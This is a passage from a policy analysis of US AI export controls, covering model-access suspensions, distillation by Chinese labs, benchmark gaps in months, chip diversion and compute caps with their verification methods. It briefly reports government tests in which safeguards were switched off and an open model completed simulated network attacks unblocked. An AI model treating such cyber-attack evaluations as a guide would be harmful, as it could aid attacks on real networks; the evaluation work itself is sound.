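The Mythos case suggests that the limit matters in practice. Anthropic never offered Mythos to the public, and Fable's safeguards block many hacking requests, so a copier would have had trouble collecting examples of the model's hacking skills. Yet by the end of September Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in those skills. Z.ai was not among the labs Anthropic had accused in February. It may have copied general programming ability from other models or developed the skills with its own training, but either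 way, keeping Mythos private didn't secure a long lead.

Withholding also makes the frontier harder to observe. In the last row of the table, the true lag has risen to 13 months, but someone who compares release dates sees a lag of only one month and might conclude that the controls had failed. A forecaster needs to know when the leading labs finished their models, and the labs don't always publish this.

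Safeguards cause a similar problem for tests. Because Fable passes some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, an outsider who tests Fable's hacking skills is partly measuring the older model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when British and American government researchers compared Kimi K3 with closed American models in July, they had the safeguards on the American models switched off. Private forecasters rarely get that access. As controls spread, governments and the labs will increasingly be the only ones who can measure the gap directly.

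### What the controls cost

Much of the harm from the June letter fell on allies. Businesses that had built Fable into their work lost access to it in the middle of tasks, usually with no remedy under their contracts. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight, and some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". Chris McGuire objected in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the controls kept Canadians from using the models while loopholes still let China get the chips used to make them.

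Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommended in April that the United States and its partners rely less on chip controls alone and also control who may use the models. A rule on access works within hours. But the June letter applied to all foreigners, allies and adversaries alike, and Anthropic had no way to tell them from Americans. A control limited to companies from China would have harmed allies much less, but it would also have added little, because Anthropic already refuses to sell to such companies and the alleged copiers used false identities.

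*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that such controls push customers towards Chinese models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the suspension, under a licence that lets anyone use it, and advertised access without borders. The paper also points out that Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) also reports that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers.

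The OpenRouter figures are weak evidence for this. Most Claude users don't access it through OpenRouter, as Epoch AI notes, and the figures cover a period that began well before the June letter. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 long before it knew about the suspension, so the suspension can have affected only the timing and advertising of the release. The loss of trust may be real, but contracts and government purchases over the next few years will be more reliable evidence of it.

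Woodward and Rogoyski compare controls on models to US control of GPS. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS signals in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems. Europe did so despite decades of alliance with Washington. Most countries can't respond to model controls by building their own frontier models, because the cost of training them grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, and the United States and China have about 90% of the relevant computing power. Running somebody else's open-weight model is a more realistic safeguard, and many of the best are Chinese.

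A ban on foreign nationals would lock fewer of the American labs' engineers out of their own models than Graylin and Rosenwasser warn. They say it would exclude most of them, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad, but many of those people have become US citizens. The letter did keep some of the people who build frontier models from using the best one for two weeks, until the government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. That exemption covered only Mythos.

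### What open weights change

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, since running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters for many users takes a lot of hardware.

Open weights also make copying easier. Anyone who runs the model can see its full probabilities for each token, which makes distillation in the strict sense possible. No company is watching for suspicious accounts, either. If Moonshot did train K3 on Fable's answers, other labs can now learn from K3 without contacting Anthropic. Controls on an American model can delay the first copy, but they don't restrict later copies made from an open Chinese model.

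The delay could still be useful if the aim is to keep attackers from using a dangerous skill until defenders have prepared. In the British and American tests, K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. K3's own safeguards didn't block the attempts, and because the model is open, anyone with enough hardware could run it, including people not bound by any American letter.

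How long this continues depends partly on Chinese companies and their government. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Countries that had relied on those models would then be as exposed as Fable's customers were in June. Weaker labs would lose free models to copy from, and outsiders would find it harder to measure how advanced China's best models are. In April, Epoch AI found that Alibaba was already keeping its best models closed while publishing the weights of most of its models.

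## What the measured gap between US and Chinese models shows

On 8 December 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the best Chinese model was only 4 points behind the leader, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the ranking.

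Artificial Analysis changed its test on 27 October, when it introduced version 5 of its index. Four complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent now make up 55% of the score, and tests with unpublished questions or answers count for 60%, up from 45%. The best Chinese model scored 46 on the new version, 12 points (21%) below the best US model's 58. Only 18 days earlier, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, had put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Chinese models can't have fallen that far behind in so little time, so the two figures must measure different things.

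The gap's increase from 12 points to 18 is better evidence of real change, because both figures come from version 5. Over about six weeks, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. But all three leading American companies released new models in November, and a few strong Chinese releases could narrow the gap again.

The gap also depends heavily on the task. When version 5 came out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a test of independent scientific research and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. On real software engineering, the best closed model in Huxiu's comparison scored 46% and DeepSeek's model scored 28%. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored only 32 on the whole index, although Anthropic had warned weeks earlier that it rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking.

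### Lags in months

Points on an index are hard to interpret, so several organisations convert them into time. Epoch AI uses its combined benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which relies on a formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all these values together to the known scores, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks.

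For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. This gap averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14 months. It reached 14 months because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. American rivals also struggled to pass GPT-4, which led the index for about a year. Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months.

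Those data end in December 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models, which were Chinese in that period, trailed the closed frontier, and found an average lag of four months. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test data. Requiring a higher score outright would have given a lag of six months. The three-month difference between the two studies therefore doesn't mean that Chinese labs had caught up by that much.

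Based on its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which is a lag of about six months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills, using 70 narrow tests. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3's lag in hacking and security skills at six to seven months. The following month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that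 the overall lag could reach nine months.

Most of the 2026 measurements therefore fall between four and eight months. None yet covers the American models released in November. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index has too short a history to show when American models first scored 47.

### One model, several lags

The disagreement between measures was especially clear for Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points, which placed it third in the world and 3 points behind Claude Fable 5. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot had published results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot's selection included no tests of hacking, very long texts or serious mathematics.

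In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated the gap in several ways. The ECI figures depend on the blogger's own estimate of K3's score, 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2), which is based on early results.

| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, compared with the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Intelligence Index, Chinese and American trend lines | 2.9 months |
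| ECI, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, Chinese and American trend lines | 6.1 months |
| ECI, time for Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview | 11 months |

At the time, agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 was good at both. The ECI estimate included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. K3 was also weak at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. Another blogger, thezvi, put the overall lag at four months or more in *On Kimi K3*, with a median guess of six.

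The last row of the table measures the gap forward in time rather than back, from the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the date when the Chinese trend line reaches that model's estimated score. In hacking, GLM-5.3 reached that score less than six months after the release.

scaling01's trend lines on the Intelligence Index showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. The gap has widened since that projection, which shows the risk of extending a trend from a few releases.

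### How a few percent can be many months

The gap looks much smaller when expressed as a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the American lead on a public leaderboard at 2.7% in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

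A gap of a few percent in score can correspond to a lag of several months. In late April 2026, Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index, scored 151.6, which was 5% below the 159.4 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The best American model had last been at K2.6's level in mid-November 2025, just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag was five months.

A 5% gap on this index is larger than it sounds because the scale has no natural zero. GPT-4 had 126 points in March 2023, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores only about 27% higher, despite all the progress between them. Chess-style ratings, which many leaderboards use, have the same problem. For a leader with about 1,500 points, a 2.7% lead is roughly 40 points, which means people would prefer its answer about 56% of the time.

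The gap in points can be converted into an approximate lag:

lag in years ≈ gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains in a year

From January to May 2026, open models trailed closed models by an average of 8 points on the ECI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress. At the pace before September 2024, 6 points a year, it would have been 16 months, so faster progress can shorten the lag in months even if the gap in points stays the same.

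Scores with a maximum hide differences in another way. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, GLM-5.2 got 91.4% and GPT-5.5 got 95.5%. The difference is only four points, but GPT-5.5 made about half as many mistakes.

### What the tests leave out

Developers can tune their models to tests whose questions are public, so CAISI also uses PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The table gives some of CAISI's scores in percent.

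| Test | Published? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench (attacking software) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

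Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. This could be because GLM-5.2 was tuned to public tests or because PortBench is difficult. The second explanation is consistent with GLM-5.2 also being far behind on ExploitBench, which is public but hard. Epoch AI has also seen open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its estimates of the lag may be too low.

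Cost matters too, because a model can often raise its score by working longer on each problem. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that three Chinese models performed comparably to leading closed models at between half and one-sixth of the price. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. But the programmer Simon Willison pointed to a cheaper Chinese model, a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that scored 50 on the older index for about three cents a task. The compute used for each answer matters more in a country short of chips, but these prices are only a rough guide to it because they also reflect profit margins and discounts.

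Comparing release dates also understates the US lead. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese labs may also hold models back, but scaling01 suspects that American labs test for longer before release, which would make the true gap about a month longer than the gap between release dates.

Most of those who publish these figures have a stake in the results. Developers choose which benchmarks they report. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also issues the chip controls, and a large gap makes that policy look successful. But a small gap could help officials who want stricter rules, so the direction of any bias is unclear. CAISI also switched off some safeguards on the American models, so customers might see lower scores. Its figures are believable mainly because Epoch AI and the British institute, which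 have different interests and used different tests, arrived at similar ones.

### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls on the lag is the difference between two numbers:

effect = lag with controls − lag without controls

Researchers can measure the actual gap between US and Chinese models, but not the gap that would have existed without the controls. That depends on how many chips Chinese labs would have bought, how well they would have used them, and how American labs would have responded.

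Estimates of the missing number usually cover chips, not models. IFP calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. That advantage would be much smaller if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a scaled-down version of its Blackwell chip. A cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from Nvidia's best chips. If these figures are right, the controls greatly limit what China can buy, assuming Beijing would let the chips in.

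The lag formula shows what this could mean for models. With compute growing 5 times a year and algorithms improving tenfold, a tenfold compute gap gives a lag of 7.1 months, close to the measured one. The controls' share of it depends on how large the compute gap would have been anyway:

| Compute gap without controls | Lag without controls | Lag due to controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 7.1 months |
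| 2 times | 2.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 5 times | 4.9 months | 2.1 months |
| 10 times | 7.1 months | 0 months |

All four rows are consistent with the same test results, so choosing between them requires evidence about why Chinese labs have less compute.

### Money, users and a late start

Chinese labs have much less money than American ones. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. That is about a thirtieth as much per firm. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. If these companies bought chips in proportion to their revenue, they would be far behind even without controls.

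Chinese labs can also spend investors' money. Z.ai went public in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by July. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The controls are also partly responsible for the labs' low revenue, since a company without enough chips can't serve as many customers. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan named both export controls and limited capital as reasons for the labs' shortage of compute. The middle rows of the table, in which the controls account for roughly two to five months of the lag, seem more plausible than either extreme.

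Some of the American lead does not come from chips. Huxiu's *别再问追没追上* (2026) points to the data American companies collect from users around the world doing real work, which the companies can use to train agents. It forecasts that Chinese models will need another one to two years to catch up on long programming tasks, although they had nearly matched American models in Chinese conversation and reading documents.

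The largest lag Epoch AI recorded, the 14 months it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4, also began too early to blame on the controls and mostly reflects OpenAI's head start. OpenAI released GPT-4 only five months after the first chip rule, and Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's A800 and H800 for months afterwards.

European labs are a rough comparison, because they could buy Nvidia's best chips freely. The French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, and it scored 135 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-R1, released four months earlier, scored 139. Free access to chips is therefore not enough to keep a lab near the frontier. The comparison also suggests that the best Chinese labs are skilled enough that they could have built stronger models with more chips.

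### What Chinese lab leaders say

Chinese AI executives have described a shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American labs used large amounts of compute for new research, while serving customers took up most of his own team's compute. GovConWire reports that industry executives also concede that Chinese chips lag far behind the best American ones.

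These statements are good evidence that the shortage affects the labs' decisions, because the executives made them even though Beijing wants Chinese companies to show that they can do without American chips. But a shortage is also a convenient explanation for a weaker model, and none of the executives estimated the delay in months. Liang's company could draw on a hedge fund's profits, so his remark about money doesn't apply to every Chinese start-up. Any lab with more customers than chips could make Lin's complaint, whatever caused its shortage.

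### Does a small gap mean that the controls failed?

Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* concludes that, at first sight, export controls haven't created a significant gap between frontier models. This is a fair objection to promises that the controls would leave China years behind. Comparing individual models also supports the conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a ninetieth of the training compute of Grok 4, which was released six months earlier, yet Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher. The compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and the scores are too close to rank the two models with confidence, but Grok 4's far greater compute clearly didn't make it proportionately more capable.

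A small gap between US and Chinese models does not show that the controls had no effect. Without them, the gap might have been smaller, or Chinese labs might have taken the lead. Distillation and borrowed methods also help keep the gap small, so Chinese labs could stay close even if the lack of chips slowed them down.

Rules also take years to affect models, because existing chips keep working after a ban and labs need months for experiments, training and testing before a release. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, but DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which the first chip rule had still allowed. Blablová and Rahman note in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

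Suppose two labs start with the same number of chips, but one lab's supply stops while the other's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. If both labs use the same methods, and these improve 3.5-fold a year, the first lab falls about five months further behind each year. If new chips take a year to affect released models, testers will find no gap after the first year and a five-month gap after the second.

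A compute shortage may also reduce the number of customers a lab can serve without lowering its models' test scores. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research and training, and then loses 30. If it protects its research, its models would do as well on capability tests as before, but it could serve only half as many customers and would lose revenue that could have paid for later models. The controls could therefore considerably damage Chinese AI companies before the capability gap widens.

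### Does the gap mean that the controls worked?

The US lead doesn't show that the controls work either, because other factors could explain it. American models were ahead before the controls could have had much effect, and American labs have more money and more user data. Beijing also reduced China's chip supply by refusing to admit most of the H200s that Washington had approved.

The United States tightened its chip controls in 2023 and again in 2024, yet Chinese models were closer to the frontier in early 2026 than when they passed GPT-4. They might have narrowed the gap faster without the controls, but we can't tell from the lag alone.

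The gap on the Intelligence Index grew by half between late October and early December, but the remote-access rule can't have weakened the models that Chinese labs released in the first days of December. It appeared only in mid-November and gave existing data centres until February to comply. Older controls may have contributed to the gap. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have five times the compute of ByteDance's main AI research team by the end of 2026, and more than 36 times DeepSeek's. At the growth rates in the table above, those ratios would mean lags of about 5 and 11 months. But ByteDance and DeepSeek face the same American rules, so the sevenfold difference between them must come mostly from money, business strategy and access to chips abroad.

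Alibaba and ByteDance train large models in foreign data centres, while other Chinese developers may depend on them much less. This difference could make the controls' effect easier to measure in 2027. If the United States enforces the new rule and the companies that rent the most foreign compute then fall behind other Chinese labs, the most likely cause would be the loss of compute, because the labs have the same government and home market and similar access to published methods. The comparison would fail if those companies received licences or moved to American data centres. Because models take time to train, results are unlikely before late 2027.

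## Whether controls slow the leading labs themselves

A control's effect on the leading American labs depends mainly on who it applies to. A ban on selling chips to China leaves American labs free to buy them, while a limit on the size of training runs would hold back the leading labs too.

### Where the unsold chips go

When chips are scarce, Nvidia can find other buyers for those it can't sell in China. According to IFP, Chinese orders take chips away from American customers when three conditions hold: both sets of orders compete for at least one manufacturing input, that input is scarce, and manufacturers would otherwise have used it for American orders. IFP considers it highly likely that new H200s made for China in 2026 meet all three. The H200 is an older chip, but it needs advanced wafers, HBM and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory in one unit. Every leading American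 AI chip competes with it for at least one of these. Chips already in stock are different because their inputs have already been used.

When BIS made H200 sales possible in January 2026, it required applicants to show that exports would not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes estimates of how much of each input the big American chip designers use each quarter, which could help check whether applicants meet this condition. If IFP is right about the shortage, hardly any application for newly made H200s could meet it.

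If memory is the bottleneck, each H200 sold to China also deprives American buyers of more than one H100e of computing power. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, while a B200 carries 192 gigabytes and has about 2.5 times the computing power. The American rule would have let Nvidia sell China at most 890,000 H200s. Their HBM is enough for about 650,000 B200s, or 1.6 million H100e, which is 7% of Nvidia's projected output for 2026. The H200s stuck in Hong Kong in November also used up HBM, without adding to either country's computing power.

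Suppose that a control moves 5% of the world's supply from China to the United States. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States. With 77% instead, the country would have 7% more. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, that is worth

ln(77 ÷ 72) ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.073 years, or about 27 days

so American developers would reach any given amount of compute 27 days sooner. The gain in capabilities is smaller, because part of progress comes from better algorithms. With algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 8.75-fold, and the same 7% is worth only 11 days. The result also depends on who gets the chips:

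| Who gets the chips | Share of world compute | Time gained in compute | Time gained in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all of them | 72% → 77% | 27 days | 11 days |
| United States, four fifths of them | 72% → 76% | 22 days | 9 days |
| The five best-equipped labs | 40% → 45% | 47 days | 20 days |
| A single lab | 12% → 17% | 139 days | 59 days |

The labs' shares are round numbers in line with Epoch AI's estimates for 2025. The last row is an extreme case, since one lab would have to outbid every other customer in the world. The gain in every row happens only once, so if the same 5% goes to American buyers each year, they stay 27 days ahead of where they would have been rather than gaining another 27 days each year. They gain nothing if they are waiting for electricity or buildings rather than chips.

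The same chips matter far more to China because it has so few. IFP estimates that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would. Unrestricted H200 exports would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Losing 7% of American supply would only reduce a 31-fold advantage to 29-fold, so exports on the scale of the American cap would shrink the advantage almost entirely by increasing China's supply.

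### What chipmakers lose

Chip controls could slow the frontier if they leave chipmakers with less money for research. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion worth of chips in April 2025, as Ahmed notes in Tom's Hardware. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), an industry analysis, puts potential Chinese demand at $40 billion to $50 billion if nothing limits supply. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, Nvidia's projected output for 2026 would sell for about $236 billion, so the Chinese market could be worth roughly a fifth of that.

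Suppose Nvidia loses 15% of its revenue, cuts research by the same share, and its chips improve 15% more slowly as a result. Performance per dollar would then grow 1.41-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold. A lab with a fixed budget would have 6% less compute after one year than it otherwise would, and 11% less after two. The loss would cancel most of the gain from diverted chips within a year and outweigh it after that.

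However, Nvidia doesn't lose 15% of its revenue if it sells the same chips to someone else. TechInsights expected Chinese orders to compete directly with those of existing customers, possibly letting Nvidia raise its prices enough to cover the US government's 25% share. If so, keeping Chinese buyers out saves American labs money. Nvidia is also profitable enough to lose a market without having to cut research. The lost revenue would matter more if the shortage ended, because Chinese orders would then add to Nvidia's sales instead of displacing other orders.

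### Does a longer lead make labs more careful?

When a rival is close behind, labs have a reason to hurry and governments have a reason to let them. Some supporters of chip controls therefore hope that a longer lead over China will allow the leading labs to be more cautious. A lab that is seven months ahead could spend three months on safety tests and still release its model first. In that case, controls on China would slow the frontier because the leading labs chose to slow down.

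The opposing argument is that controls intensify the race. Beijing may see them as an attempt to hold China down, spend more on AI, and become less willing to agree to common limits. American labs and politicians can then point to China's effort as a reason to go faster. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project, which he expects to be less adversarial than projects run by one country or by big technology companies. But his plan also relies on chip controls and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase.

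Neither argument pays enough attention to competition inside the United States. A lab can afford to slow down only by its lead over its nearest rival:

room for caution = min(lead over Chinese labs, lead over other American labs)

Three American companies share the top of the rankings, and no model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months. If a lab is one month ahead of its closest American rival, increasing its lead over China from seven months to twelve doesn't let it slow down any more without being overtaken. The longer lead helps only if the American labs slow down together, which would probably require a law or an agreement.

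American labs rushed to get chips in 2023 even though no Chinese model matched GPT-4 that year, which also suggests that they hurry even without a close Chinese rival. The success of ChatGPT probably explains most of the rush, so it isn't a clean test. Still, Chinese competition seems to affect the pace of frontier AI much less than customers and domestic rivals do, and it's uncertain whether it speeds progress up or slows it down.

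### How a compute cap would work

A compute cap would directly constrain the leading labs by limiting how much compute a training run or a developer could use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes how a worldwide cap could work. Governments would first agree on a threshold and on who may own how many chips. A registry would record each advanced chip and its owner from the factory onwards, and cloud companies would check the identity of large customers. Inspectors would then compare the registry with the chips in data centres and with records of how those chips were used.

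Inspectors could also check chips remotely. A server can confirm a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Belfield describes another proposal, in which an auditor sends challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be running an unreported training job. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

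Existing compute thresholds are much weaker than a cap because crossing them only triggers duties, such as reporting or safety testing. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required reports on computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that such rules depend on figures from developers and cloud companies, which no government has the technical means to check independently.

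A registry that covered only giant data centres couldn't enforce a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster just under the American reporting threshold could do that much computation in three days, and 800 H100s could do it in a year. The November 2026 rule on remote access starts at about 760 H100s, so the US government is already trying to track groups of chips of roughly that size, though only for Chinese customers.

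### What is technically feasible

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring and limiting the use of AI hardware by how close they are to working. The ones most useful for a treaty are the least developed. The table lists five of the monitoring methods.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | Leaves out privately owned data centres |
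| Measuring a site's power use | Usable now for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Software that recognises AI training from power use and data traffic | Usable now if operators cooperate | Nobody has systematically tested it against deception |
| Checking the identity of cloud customers | Near-term | Providers would have to share information |
| Meters inside the chip that count operations | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

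Software that recognises AI training has reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only when operators weren't trying to hide anything. No study has published a false-alarm rate for power monitoring. Inspectors could use both methods to decide which sites to visit, but neither is reliable enough to prove a violation.

Meters inside the chips would give much stronger evidence. In one design, thousands of small security blocks count down an allowance of computation, and the chip needs a new licence to continue once it runs out. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia made the counters for debugging, and they offer little protection against an owner determined to tamper with them. Ansari argues that it may be enough for tampering to leave traces,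 as with nuclear inspections, so governments don't need tamper-proof chips.

Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If chipmakers started now, inspectors could rely on the meters between 2032 and 2034. Older chips without meters would still be around, and Chinese manufacturers would have to fit meters too. A cap that began before 2030 would therefore have to rely on registries, power data and site visits.

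Belfield is more optimistic because so few companies are involved. Many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for the goods covered by nuclear export rules. He expects only five to ten companies to be able to train frontier models, which would make a cap near the frontier much easier to check than one well below it.

### How better methods erode a cap

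A cap doesn't affect a forecast until developers would otherwise have exceeded it. After that, the compute in each training run stops growing, but algorithms keep improving. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, physical compute accounts for about 42% of the growth in effective compute. At the newer rates of 5-fold and 10-fold, the share is 41%. Stopping the growth of physical compute would therefore slow the growth of effective compute by about two fifths. If the cap also halved the pace of algorithmic progress, the slowdown would be about 70%.

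Suppose that a dangerous capability needs K times the compute that the cap allows. If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, it comes within reach after

t = ln K ÷ ln a

years. At 3.5 times a year, a capability that needs 100 times the capped compute becomes possible in ln 100 ÷ ln 3.5 = 3.7 years. The uncertainty about algorithmic progress makes a large difference:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Years until 10 times the cap is within reach | Years until 100 times the cap is within reach |
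|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3.5 times | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 times | 0.6 | 1.2 |

These times are too short if the cap also slows research. A hundredfold gain takes 7.2 years at the 13-month doubling time that Forethought calculated for a developer with fixed compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model of slower compute growth, algorithmic progress would eventually fade if experiment compute stopped growing.

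How much a cap slows research depends on what it limits. A cap on single training runs leaves a lab free to run any number of smaller experiments, and Barnett's study of past innovations suggests that labs would still develop many useful methods. A cap on a developer's total compute would slow research more, because experiments would compete with training and serving customers for the same compute, but regulators would have to monitor everything the company does with its chips.

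### Lowering the cap over time

To keep the same capability out of reach, a regulator would have to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improve. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, with algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year, the cap would fall as follows:

| Years after the start | Cap (FLOP) | H100s that could reach it in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 8,000 |
| 1 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 2,300 |
| 2 | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 650 |
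| 3 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 190 |
| 4 | 6.7 × 10²³ | 53 |

After four years the cap would be below the training compute of Llama 2, a model from 2023. Inspectors would have to look for groups of about 50 chips, which many universities and small companies own, so they would have to check thousands of organisations instead of Belfield's five to ten companies. Lowering the cap therefore compensates for better algorithms but makes verification much harder, while most chips would still lack the meters Ansari describes.

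The regulator also has to find out how fast algorithms are improving. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models regularly and adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model used. This works only if developers disclose their compute and their best models. Even with full disclosure, a cap that changes once a year would allow effective compute to rise 3.5-fold between revisions, so the regulator would have to set it 3.5 times lower to be safe.

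Some experts want compute thresholds to rise rather than fall. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Belfield also describes a threshold that rises over time. A rising threshold is meant to concentrate oversight on the few largest models, which keep growing. But a regulator who wants to prevent a particular capability needs a threshold that falls, so a law that uses one threshold for both purposes will serve at least one of them badly.

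### The bills of late 2026

No American law caps training compute, but members of Congress have proposed several bills that would restrict frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists the three with the broadest scope as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

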